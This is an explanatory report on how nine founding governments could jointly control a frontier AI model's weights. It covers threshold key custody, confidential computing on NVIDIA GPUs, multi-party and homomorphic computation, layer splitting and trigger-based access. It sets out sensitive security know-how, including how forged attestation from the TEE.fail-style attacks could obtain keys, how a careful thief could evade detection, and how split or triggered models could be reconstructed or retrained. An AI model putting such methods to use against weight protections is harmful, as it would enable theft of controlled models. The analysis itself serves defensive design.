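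The founders could also demand an inventory of checkpoints, with a fingerprint and location for each, and compare it with the schedule on which the training software saved them. A gap in the series would be suspicious, but this comparison would not reveal extra copies. Searching the developer's drives for known fingerprints would not find every copy either, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. Engineers often make smaller versions of a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits. These versions work nearly as well, but their fingerprints don't match any on the list. Sharif's draft includes a record that ties a rounded model to its original, but a developer hiding a rounded model would be unlikely to create that record.

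The weights, unlike the root key, have spent months on ordinary drives, so the founders cannot verify that no other readable copy exists. Even a developer who deleted every copy would still have the training data, the code and the staff who know how to use them. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to guard the weights and any research or software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. But no way of storing the weights can stop the developer itself from building one. The draft treaty in MacAskill's note addresses this by requiring members to get the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations.

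Shared storage protects the founders much better against each other than against whoever trained the model. If the United States were to seize the data centres, as MacAskill fears, a split data key would prevent it from opening the encrypted copies, but it would have little need for them if it also found an old unencrypted checkpoint on a drive there.

### Published rules for opening stored weights

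The *SL5 Standard* is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by a non-profit task force. The task force thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, but says this does not imply endorsement. The name refers to Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, which the task force wants companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. The draft sets out what companies should do and contains little information about what they do now.

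Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorization, in which two authorized people must approve a sensitive operation. Each company would decide which operations to cover, with emphasis on those that involve its most capable models or the keys protecting them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearances. The rule is needed, they say, because private companies cannot vet their staff well enough to rule out a spy.

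A company could enforce dual authorization through cryptographic split knowledge or through what the draft calls "multi-party authorization workflows". Split knowledge is stronger. If two custodians each hold a share of the data key, neither can open the file alone, whatever happens to the company's software. In a workflow, a program waits for two people to approve and then fetches a complete key stored elsewhere, so an administrator who controls the program may be able to bypass the approvals.

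Either way, both people work for the same company. The arrangement protects the company from one dishonest employee, but the company's leaders could give both of them an order, just as ICANN's leaders could order its staff. A government that distrusted the company would want its own share.

OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing for AI, has published a design called the Weight Custody Manifest that involves two separate organisations. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its release as a developer preview that September. The design is meant for a company that builds a model and a customer who insists on running it on machines the customer controls. Once the weights leave the builder's data centre, the builder has only a contract to rely on.

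OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The builder and a custodian both sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, such as which software may run. The custodian operates a service that releases the data key only after a machine proves that it meets those conditions, a step known as key release. The service must also be set up in advance to accept only a particular manifest. Otherwise, somebody could write one with looser conditions, sign it with two keys of their own and present it as genuine.

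In a small public example that Siddique tried, the service released a placeholder key to a machine that reported the approved software and refused one that reported a modified version. Both reports were synthetic, so the example tested the rules' logic, not the hardware. OPAQUE told Pogorelec's publication that it had also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and on protected servers from AMD and Intel.

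The two signatures make the conditions a joint decision, but the custodian's service applies them. An operator who extracted the data key from that service could ignore the manifest. MacAskill's nine founders could use nine such services, each run by a different government and holding one share of the key. Each founder would check the machine's evidence for itself, and the machine could rebuild the key only after six founders had separately sent their shares.

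## Running jointly held weights inside protected hardware

Nine governments can each hold a share of the data key, but any machine that runs the model must hold the whole key and the readable weights, and someone has physical control of that machine. An enclave is meant to keep the weights hidden from the machine's owner. It is a part of a processor or server whose memory the operator should not be able to read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. If the founders in MacAskill's proposal sent their shares only to enclaves, they could in principle run the model in an American data centre without giving the United States a copy.

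This protection is fairly new for AI chips. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100, which it called the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's name for the technique. To provide the protection, the GPU must work with a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory an Intel or AMD processor encrypts. The enclave consists of the virtual machine and the GPUs attached to it.

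### From a locked file to a running model

Before anyone switches the machine on, the founders agree on the software that may load the weights, and each sets its key-release service to accept only that software's fingerprint. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide for companies that run one firm's model on another firm's servers, the parties can usually do this without reading all of each other's code, though a high-security project may want a source review or a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Governments that distrust each other would surely want such a build, because nobody can tell from a fingerprint what the software does.

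The site operator puts the GPUs into confidential mode and resets them. Firmware, the software built into each GPU, wipes the chip's memory and sets up a hardware firewall. The operator then starts the virtual machine. As it loads, the main processor calculates a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, called a measurement, which the operator should be unable to change.

The virtual machine and the GPU also need a private channel, since the operator can tap the connection between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the two set one up with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The version that uses points on a curve has the same arithmetic as joint decryption. The virtual machine picks a secret number a and sends a·G, the GPU picks b and sends b·G, and each multiplies the point it receives by its own number. Both get ab·G,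 which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out, and use it to make the keys that encrypt their traffic.

The hardware then performs attestation by signing a statement about which device and software are running. NVIDIA burns a different private key into each GPU at the factory. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key that NVIDIA's certificates link to the factory key. The main processor signs a similar report containing the measurement of the virtual machine. Each founder's service checks both signatures, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate, and compares the measurements with the approved ones. A GPU in developer mode, which has its protections turned off, fails the check, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). A founder can leave the GPU check to NVIDIA's online service or run it locally, which avoids relying on NVIDIA's server, but the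 founder's list of revoked certificates may then be out of date.

Each founder also sends the virtual machine a random number to include in its report, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. The virtual machine creates its own private and public keys and puts the public key in the report. Otherwise the operator could forward a genuine report alongside the operator's own public key and read the contributions that the founders encrypt with it.

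Once all of a founder's checks pass, it encrypts its contribution with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. With joint decryption, the contribution can't be used to decrypt any other file, even if somebody has compromised the enclave. When six contributions have arrived, the virtual machine works out the data key, decrypts the weights and compares their fingerprint with the agreed one. It then re-encrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs, which decrypt them and keep them in memory.

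A 1 TB model would fit in the GPU memory of one server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s, from the chip generation after the H100. Each GPU had 183 GB of usable memory, for a total of almost 1.5 TB. Large encrypted transfers ran at about 10 GB a second per GPU. If all eight GPUs loaded at once and the drives kept up, each would receive its 125 GB share of the model in about 13 seconds.

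### Consent that acts once

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to later requests. This is an advantage for a business, but it means that the six founding governments approve only the loading of the model, and nothing it does after those 13 seconds.

ICANN's HSM also requires consent only at the start of a session, but the Crypto Officers stay to watch. The session ends within hours, whereas an AI service may run for months.

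A restart does require new consent. The keys that protect the session disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so the machine has to attest again. But the founders would not reconsider their decision at each restart, because a widely used model runs on many servers. If a thousand servers each restarted once a month, the founders would receive about 33 requests a day, too many for their cabinets to discuss. Each founder would instead let its service approve any machine with the right evidence, and the quorum's decision would become a standing rule. A founder could withdraw from the rule by changing its settings, but servers already running would continue.

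The approved software could make consent expire. For example, it could erase the weights unless six founders signed a renewal every day, much like a run licence for a chip. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a related system, in which a model's owner could let other people run the model on their own machines without seeing the weights, and could limit how much they used it. Such limits work only while the enclave protects the weights, because an operator who extracts the weights can run them with software that has no limits.

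The software also has to check who is sending requests. If the United States took over the building and the enclave answered every request, the United States would have full use of the model without reading the weights. The founders would want the enclave to accept only requests that the project had signed, though even the answers to those can leak information about the model.

### Where the weights are readable

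The weights pass through several places during this process, and their protection varies by place. NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs includes the H100 and H200, and its Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300.

| Place | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Server's main memory | Encrypted in the memory chips, readable to software in the virtual machine | Same |
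| Connection from main processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's main memory | Readable, behind access controls | Sources disagree |
| GPU's calculating circuits | Readable | Readable |
| Links between GPUs in one server | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

The links between GPUs mostly carry intermediate results, so tapping them would reveal less than tapping the connection to the main processor, which carries the weights themselves. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, in which a passive observer of that connection could rebuild a neural network exactly. Confidential mode encrypts the traffic that Hermes relied on.

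Sources disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt the GPU's main memory, where the weights spend nearly all their time. The H100 is not in dispute, since NVIDIA states that its main memory "is not encrypted" and that the chip computes on plain data there. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, wrote that the B100, a Blackwell chip, adds memory encryption, but they had not tested one because no cloud provider then offered it in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they took the protection as given and measured only its overhead. Jain and colleagues, however, wrote that neither generation encrypts this memory and that access controls alone protect it. Verma and Drean (2026) ran B300s for *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* and likewise place the GPU's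 memory among the parts that stay unencrypted.

NVIDIA's own documents suggest that the second view is right but don't settle it. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic to its memory. The entry for the B200 contains no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur omit main memory from their list of the links that Blackwell encrypts, although they briefly mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories". The B200 probably protects its memory as the H100 does, by controlling access. A government planning to rely on the answer should get it from NVIDIA in writing.

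Encrypting the memory would not remove the problem, because the circuits can only multiply decrypted numbers, but it would help against someone who could read the memory chips directly. Those chips sit in the same package as the GPU, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues judged that probing them would be difficult and very likely to destroy the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to interpret. They aim to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy.

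### The software, the maker and the operator

Once the weights are in the GPUs, the founders depend on the approved software. Confidential computing keeps outsiders away from that software but doesn't protect against a flaw or back door inside it. NVIDIA's guide therefore excludes threats from malicious software in the approved package, vulnerable code that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Programs for serving large models are big and change often, and every change produces a new measurement that the founders have to approve. If they take a month to approve an urgent security patch, the flaw stays open during that time.

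In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that reduces how much software has to be trusted. Its main purpose is to keep customers' prompts encrypted outside protected hardware, but the same approach can protect weights. A small loader program in a protected virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chip, so the design can also cover chips without their own enclave. The loader runs only code that Anthropic's build system has signed. Because Anthropic controls that system, the founders would need six of the nine to sign each version of the code instead, which is an ordinary use of threshold signing.

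The founders would depend even more on the hardware makers. They can trust an attestation only because NVIDIA, Intel or AMD vouches for the key that signed it. Anyone who controlled a maker's signing keys could certify a fake device or sign altered firmware that leaked the weights. All three companies are American, so the US government, which the arrangement is supposed to restrain, could put legal pressure on them. The founders could ask for shared custody of the makers' signing keys, and key ceremonies are well suited to that. But the makers might be hard to persuade because they use these keys for all their customers.

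The other eight governments could currently learn little by inspecting the hardware. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, tried to work out how the H100's protection operates. Most of it is closed, so they pieced together an account from patents, talks, published parts of the code and the messages they could intercept. They could not be sure which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. They also point to a long series of flaws that researchers have found in the Intel and AMD protections the GPU relies on.

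The operator can always stop the model by switching off the server, cutting its network connection or refusing to start the virtual machine. Confidential computing does not prevent this. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States could therefore block half of the project's compute regardless of the voting rules.

### What the protection costs

Protected hardware usually slows a model down by a few per cent. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, found that every command from the main processor to a B200 GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode.

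They then checked whether this explained the slowdown of a real program. A B200 GPU running vLLM, a popular program for serving models, took 4.51 milliseconds to add one piece of text to each of eight answers. During that time, the CPU sent the GPU about 185 commands. An overhead of 12 microseconds per command should have added about 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds to 6.79, an increase of about 50%. Software can almost eliminate this overhead by having the GPU record a fixed sequence of commands and replay it in response to a single command. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

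In Asad and Grunseid's tests, badly configured systems lost 30–40% of their speed, and well-configured ones lost about 1–3%. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for short answers and about 1% for answers eight times as long, because reading the prompt requires a burst of encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Training on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer, except for one run with less precise numbers, which took 24% longer.

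Other measurements are broadly similar for inference and less favourable for training. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on a single H100, and NVIDIA reported losses of 1–7.5% on B300s. Verma and Drean found extra delays ranging from about 1% with adapted software to over 100% with unadapted software on a lightly loaded server. In their tests, training was 18–32% slower on H200s and B300s. Their company, Tinfoil, runs all its models in enclaves, so it has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. However, they were adjusting existing models with different software, and their highest training figures come from a method that updates only a small fraction of the weights.

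A 13% slowdown would add about 12 days to a 90-day training run. That delay would be tolerable for attested training, but the figure comes from a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the links between servers or test whether the protection keeps anyone out. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers. GPUs can normally exchange data directly with the network, but NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential mode, so the data must pass through the main processors. For H100s in the cloud, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB a second, compared with 40 GB without the protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that puts 72 GPUs in one protected domain, which is plenty for running a model but far fewer than a training cluster has.

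### What the owner of the building can do

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on the processors these enclaves depend on. A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The contents of an older type of Intel enclave, with the ability to change them, and a way round AMD's attestation | About $50 | A short time with the server, then control of its software |
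| WireTap | The attestation key of a server with the same type of Intel enclave | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys from current Intel servers, secrets from an AMD protected virtual machine, and a way to pass NVIDIA's checks without the protection | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software |

Of the three attacks, TEE.fail matters most for AI because it worked on the current generation of server memory. None of them read the weights out of a GPU's own memory, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge evidence that an unprotected machine is protected, then wait for the founders to send it the data key.

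Even if the founders run separate services in separate countries, they all check for the same hardware maker's signature, so a forged report that fools one of them would fool all nine. A six-of-nine threshold protects against five dishonest or careless founders, but not against false evidence that all nine believe in good faith.

The founders would probably not notice, either. The real machine would keep working, and each founder would see a normal request and a valid report. Their best chance of noticing would be through the records of their key-release services. They could list the identity of every chip at installation and refuse all others, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless. They could also investigate if a listed chip appeared to be in two places at once, or if there were more key releases than restarts at the site. A careful thief could avoid these checks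 by taking over a listed server and using its identity at the next expected restart.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's guide also excludes physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur had excluded only sophisticated physical attacks. They counted basic ones as covered, including those that use devices attached to a server's memory connections. It is debatable whether an attack using a $50 device is basic or sophisticated.

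The exclusion is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers and about a dishonest administrator working remotely, and it can count on the company's guards to keep strangers away from the machines. But the makers' exclusion also covers the attacker the founders want to stop. In MacAskill's scenario, a government that had seized a data centre would control the guards, the other staff and the doors, could take as long as it liked, and could practise on identical servers bought on the open market.

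An HSM is much better protected against that attacker. It does little except hold keys and sign, so its makers can enclose it in a casing with sensors and have it erase the key when somebody tries to open it. It is also small enough to fit in a safe that the custodians choose. ICANN keeps its HSMs switched off in sealed bags for nearly the whole year.

A GPU server can have very little of this protection. Asad and Grunseid's GPUs each drew between about 550 and 960 watts under load, so eight of them need roughly 4 to 8 kilowatts, and matching cooling, while the model is in use. Technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, so a casing that erased everything when opened would cause frequent interruptions. Resetting a GPU wipes its memory, but no mechanism resets it when somebody tampers with the server around it.

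The founders could put their own inspectors, seals and cameras in the data centre, as ICANN does in its ceremony room. The host could still throw the inspectors out, but the other founders would know and could refuse to release any more keys. If the software also needed a daily renewal, the host would have less than a day to extract the weights before the running machines erased them. These safeguards would be a real improvement, provided that the host had not already extracted the weights in secret.

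### The decryption clause

MacAskill proposed splitting the weights only if it was technically feasible, and current hardware can carry out the six-of-nine rule. Six governments can check an enclave separately and release the key together using commercially available products, and running the model this way adds only a few per cent of overhead. The rule would be well worth having against criminals, spies without access to the building, and an employee who wants to steal the model.

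The clause, however, is meant to restrain the United States. If the model had never run there, the United States would need the help of five other founders or a convincing forgery to obtain the weights. Once American servers had loaded the model, the United States would have machines containing the weights and jurisdiction over the companies that designed the protection.

The same applies to any other founder with a data centre. Each country that ran the model would physically possess a copy, though without the hold over NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. In practice, the rule that any six founders must agree would hold only as long as no host had both the skill and the will to break into its own servers.

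The founders could release the key only to sites in countries they trusted more, but if they left out the United States, the project could not run its best model on half of its compute. They could also load the weights on as few servers as possible and keep inspectors beside those servers. Neither measure would give the other founders the kind of control they would have over a signing key, because the host would still have the weights in its building, protected by equipment that was not designed to stop the host from getting at them.

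## Running weights without ever putting them together

An enclave leaves the weights readable inside a machine that belongs to one of the parties. Threshold signers never assemble their key, and in principle a model can also run without anyone assembling its weights. In multi-party computation, several parties hold shares of secret numbers and calculate a result together, and nobody learns more about the secrets than the result reveals. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to do this for anything a computer can calculate, which includes running a model. Weights therefore don't have to be decrypted before use, but running a model without decrypting them takes more computation.

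If the founders in MacAskill's proposal could afford to run the model without ever putting its weights together, they would get nearly everything they want from the decryption clause. An American data centre would hold only one share of the weights, so the United States could take the building apart without learning anything about the model. Running the model would also require the founders' continuing consent, because it would stop as soon as too few of them were taking part.

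### Why a layer is harder than a signature

Suppose part of a layer has two weights, 3 and 9, and receives the inputs 2 and 1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 6 + 9 = 15, or 2 on the clock of 13. Ana and Ben can do the same calculation with shares that add up to the weights on that clock. Ana holds 5 and 1, so she gets 10 + 1 = 11. Ben holds 11 and 8, so he gets 22 + 8 = 30, which wraps round to 4. Their results add up to 15, which is again 2 on the clock.

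But Ana and Ben have now seen both the inputs and the output. If the inputs are ever 1 and 0, the output is the first weight. With other inputs, each run gives an equation in the two weights, and two independent equations are enough to solve for both.

The same linear algebra works on a real layer. If the layer takes in 4,096 numbers at a time, 4,096 independent sets of inputs determine all of its weights. The model processes one set for each token (a word or piece of a word), so about 3,000 words of text could be enough.

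The parties therefore have to keep the inputs and outputs in shares too, which means multiplying one shared secret by another. If the weight is w = w1 + w2 and the input is x = x1 + x2, then

w·x = w1·x1 + w1·x2 + w2·x1 + w2·x2

Ana can calculate the first product and Ben the last, but each of the middle two needs a number from both of them.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, describe the usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991. A dealer picks random numbers u and v, calculates z = u·v, and gives Ana and Ben shares of all three. Ana and Ben then tell each other enough to work out d = w − u and e = x − v, and use the identity

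w·x = z + d·v + e·u + d·e

Both know d and e, so each can multiply their own shares of v and u by these numbers. One of them also adds d·e.

For example, suppose w is 3, split into shares 5 and 11, and x is 2, split into shares 6 and 9. The dealer picks u = 4 (shares 1 and 3) and v = 10 (shares 7 and 3), so z is 40, which wraps round to 1 (shares 8 and 6). Then d is −1, or 12 on the clock, and e is −8, or 5. Ana calculates 8 + 84 + 5 + 60 = 157, which wraps round to 1. Ben calculates 6 + 36 + 15 = 57, which wraps round to 5. Their results add up to 6, which is 3 × 2. Ana and Ben learn nothing from the 12 and the 5, because u and v could have been any numbers.

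Ana and Ben can do all the multiplications in one layer with a single exchange of messages. Each layer needs the previous layer's results, so they have to repeat the exchange at every layer, for every token. They also have to trust the dealer, who knows u and could work out the weight if either of them revealed d. They could instead generate the random numbers together, but that takes more computation and communication.

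Other steps need more than additions and multiplications. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, needs exponentials and a division. Even comparing two numbers is difficult. Shares of 5 and 11 stand for 3, while shares of 5 and 6 stand for 11, so Ana cannot tell from her 5 whether the number is small or large. The parties can approximate such steps with long chains of multiplications or use lookup tables that a dealer has prepared. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how some systems switch techniques for these steps and treat them as a circuit of operations on single bits.

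To produce a Schnorr signature, s = r + c·x, the signers multiply the secret x just once, by a number c that everyone knows. They can publish s with the mask r still in it, because the relying party's check accounts for the mask. By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications of one secret by another for each token, and each layer has to work on the true values from the layer before, which the parties can hold only in shares.

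The six-of-nine rule makes this harder still. When parties multiply their Shamir shares of two secrets, they get points on a new curve whose height at 0 is the product of the secrets and whose degree is the sum of the original curves' degrees. In a 2-of-3 group, two lines give a parabola, which three points determine, so the three parties can multiply without a dealer. With a threshold of six, two curves of degree five give a curve of degree ten, which takes eleven points to determine. There are only nine founders, so they would need prepared random numbers, as Ana and Ben did. A five-of-nine rule would allow the simpler method, but only if all nine founders took part in every multiplication.

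### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 2, the machine can add them to get an encrypted 5 or multiply them to get an encrypted 6, without learning any of these numbers. The founders could encrypt the weights with a key they hold in shares, let any data centre run the model, and jointly decrypt each answer. They would not need to exchange messages at every layer.

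Researchers have mostly built systems to protect customers rather than to keep the weights split. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the user encrypts a query and sends it to a server that holds readable weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also encrypts only the inputs and treats the weights as ordinary constants. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights secret from the customer, but the server that runs the model has them.

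The term "model privacy" is easy to misread for this reason. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that 49 protect both the input and the model, where protecting the model means hiding it from the customer. A company that sells access to its model needs that protection, but the founders need to hide the weights from the server.

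Encrypting the weights as well would take considerably more computation. In the type of encryption that Jayashankar and colleagues use, an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the machine has to refresh it, which is slow. Their test on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, needed 5,890 refreshes even with unencrypted weights. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes an extra step that isn't needed when one of them is unencrypted.

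Memory would be another problem. The weights of Llama 3 8B normally take up about 16 GB. Converting them into the form this encryption needs increased that to 112 TB, which Jayashankar and colleagues reduced to 982 GB by exploiting repetition in the converted weights. Encryption would hide that repetition and double the space each converted value takes up, so the encrypted weights would need about 224 TB with the same layout.

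Softmax is slow under homomorphic encryption too. Yu and colleagues found that steps of this kind take more than 70% of the time when a model generates text this way. One softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds, which they cut to 22.2 seconds by using a second type of encryption for the division.

### How slow it is

Some researchers have tested multi-party computation on language models. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran models on two servers, using a fresh set of lookup keys from a dealer for every query. Das and colleagues collected published results from earlier systems, including BumbleBee, which involves a server and its customer, and PUMA, which involves three servers.

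| Source | Model | Who computes | Time | Data exchanged | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One server, 8 GPUs | 21.6 s to process a 128-token prompt | Encrypted query and answer | The server |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | One server, 8 GPUs | 43 s to the first token | Encrypted query and answer | The server |
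| Ma and colleagues | GPT-Neo, a smaller model | Two servers, one GPU each | 5.1 s for a 128-token input | 3.9 GB, plus 66 GB of one-time keys | Both servers, by default |
| BumbleBee, in Das and colleagues | 7 billion weights | A server and its customer | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | The server |
| PUMA, in Das and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Three servers on a fast local network | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token | No server alone |

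These figures are only a rough guide to the overhead, because the systems make different assumptions. Das and colleagues checked every pair of the 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable results.

One of the GPUs that Jayashankar and colleagues used produces the first token in 0.02 seconds without encryption. The encrypted version took about 2,000 times as long on eight of these GPUs and didn't hide the weights.

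PUMA comes closest to what the founders need, because its three servers can hold both the weights and the text in shares. At 164 seconds per token, a 500-token answer, about a page, would take almost 23 hours. For a model with 405 billion weights, Das and colleagues estimate 2.6 hours and 119 GB per token, so the same page would take about 54 days. An ordinary server running a model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token.

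Lookup keys save time during the calculation but require a lot of preparation. The largest model in the review to run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights. It ran in 2024 on a system called SIGMA, which took 38 seconds for one pass through the model and used 419 GB of one-time keys. For 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues estimate 115 seconds and 1.4 TB of keys, which would take another 20 minutes to send over the same local network.

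A threshold signature takes milliseconds to calculate. With FROST, each signer sends about a hundred bytes in two rounds, so signers on different continents mostly wait for messages to travel. That wait matters far more for a model, which needs new exchanges at every layer. Ma and colleagues estimated that BERT-base, a small language model, would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one with a 4-millisecond delay, which is a small fraction of the delay between Washington and Tokyo.

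Most of these systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. Das and colleagues count 55 of the 62 in this group, and distrustful governments would be unwise to rely on that assumption. A founder could add an error to its share and change the answer without the others noticing. The parties can detect the error by attaching a check value to every share, but they usually then have to abandon the calculation, so a single founder could still stop the model. Xue and colleagues estimate that such checks increase the key material for one BERT-base query from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB.

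Collusion would be harder to notice. If six founders secretly pooled their shares, they would have the whole model, and the other three would see the calculation continue as normal.

Homomorphic encryption, at least, is improving quickly. Jayashankar and colleagues took twice as long as You and colleagues to process a prompt of the same length, on more expensive GPUs. For now, the founders could use multi-party computation for a small model, or for a few questions important enough to justify a day's wait, but not to run a public service.

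### Giving each party some of the layers

A model's layers run one after another, so the founders could put different layers in different countries and pass the intermediate results along. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B over the internet. The model's owner kept the first and last layers, and two groups of servers each held half of the rest. Speed fell from about 40 tokens a second to about one, still more than a hundred times as fast as PUMA, and the data exchanged came to megabytes, not gigabytes.

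Each server has its own layers in readable form, so this is not multi-party computation in the cryptographic sense, despite the paper's title. In this test, each server held about 41% of the weights. Three servers held each half so they could check each other's results, which also tripled the number of readable copies.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct the whole model as long as one server stays honest. But a founder could copy its own layers without leaving a trace, then train replacements for the layers it lacked. This would probably take much less computing power than training a new model. If the founder was also allowed to use the model, it could record its prompts and the numbers that reached its layers. These records would show exactly what the missing earlier layers produced for each prompt, and the founder could train the replacements to produce the same numbers.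 Das and colleagues mention successful attacks on related schemes, in which researchers recovered weights that a system had shuffled to hide them, and recovered inputs from a split model's intermediate results.

Splitting the model by layers gives each founder continuing control over the official service, because the model stops if any founder withdraws its layers. But a six-of-nine rule would require the founders to hold overlapping sets of layers, as with plain chunks in storage, so each could copy even more of the model.

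### Keeping back a small part

The founders could also release most of the model and jointly control only a small part that it cannot work without. Protecting a small part adds relatively little computing overhead. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a system that keeps only the most sensitive parts of a model in an enclave. The system produced 8.44 tokens a second and took about twice as long as a GPU alone.

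*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) explores a scheme in which anyone can download the model but needs the owner's permission for each use. The user sends the owner a fingerprint of the input, and the owner returns a permission that is valid only for that input. The permission can be a digital signature, so six of the nine founders could issue it by threshold signing.

The hard part is making the model depend on the permission. Cheng and colleagues point out that if the program simply checks the signature before running the model, anyone who has the program can delete the check. They want to entangle the check with the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this is possible if one can scramble a program so completely that its code reveals nothing useful, but the known ways of doing that are far too slow for a language model. They also prove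 that no scheme can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers, who could learn the model from the answers alone.

OML 1.0, the version that was built, relies on a different kind of fingerprint, trained into the model so that its owner can detect unauthorised use afterwards. Users put down a deposit, which they lose if the owner catches them. This may deter companies, but it would hardly deter a government that had seized the most capable model in the world.

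The founders could instead keep the small part in shares and run it by multi-party computation, while each of them ran the rest normally. No founder could delete a check to get around this, because no founder's machine would hold the whole part. But each founder would see the part's inputs and outputs. If the part were a single table of weights with 4,096 inputs, any founder could solve for it after 4,096 independent uses, just as Ana and Ben could solve for their two weights. A part with several layers would be harder to work out, though a founder could still train a replacement on the recorded inputs and outputs. Making the part larger would slow this down but also bring back the overhead of multi-party computation.

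### Training a model to need a joint trigger

*Consensus Learning with Multi-Party Perturbation Triggers for Secure Model Access* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds permission to use the model into its training. Several parties together create a trigger, a pattern of small changes to the input that carries features identifying each of them. The model is trained to answer correctly only when the trigger is present.

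Zhang and colleagues tested this on small images, such as handwritten digits and faces. The model's accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of an unprotected model's with the trigger but fell below 10% without it, which is no better than guessing when there are ten possible answers. The method adds almost no computation when the model runs, since the model's structure stays the same.

These results describe a model that receives the wrong inputs. A founder with the weights on its own machine could instead change the model, by training it further on ordinary examples without the trigger until it learned to answer those too. The weights already contain what the model needs to recognise the images, so this would probably take far fewer examples than the original training. The founder could also save a triggered input from an authorised session and try to extract the trigger, or search for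 a pattern that makes the model answer correctly. It could do all of this offline, without asking the other founders for another trigger.

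## Keeping a copy from leaving while the model is in use

The attacks on joint triggers start from a copy of the weights, but someone without one can still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Signatures are public too, but collecting any number of them does not help anyone else sign.

### What the output gives away

Cryptographers define a secure signature scheme with a game. An attacker chooses a message and receives a valid signature on it, then repeats this as many times as their resources allow, using earlier signatures to choose later messages. They win if they can then produce a valid signature on a message they did not submit. A scheme is secure only if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. ICANN can therefore publish every signature made with the root key.

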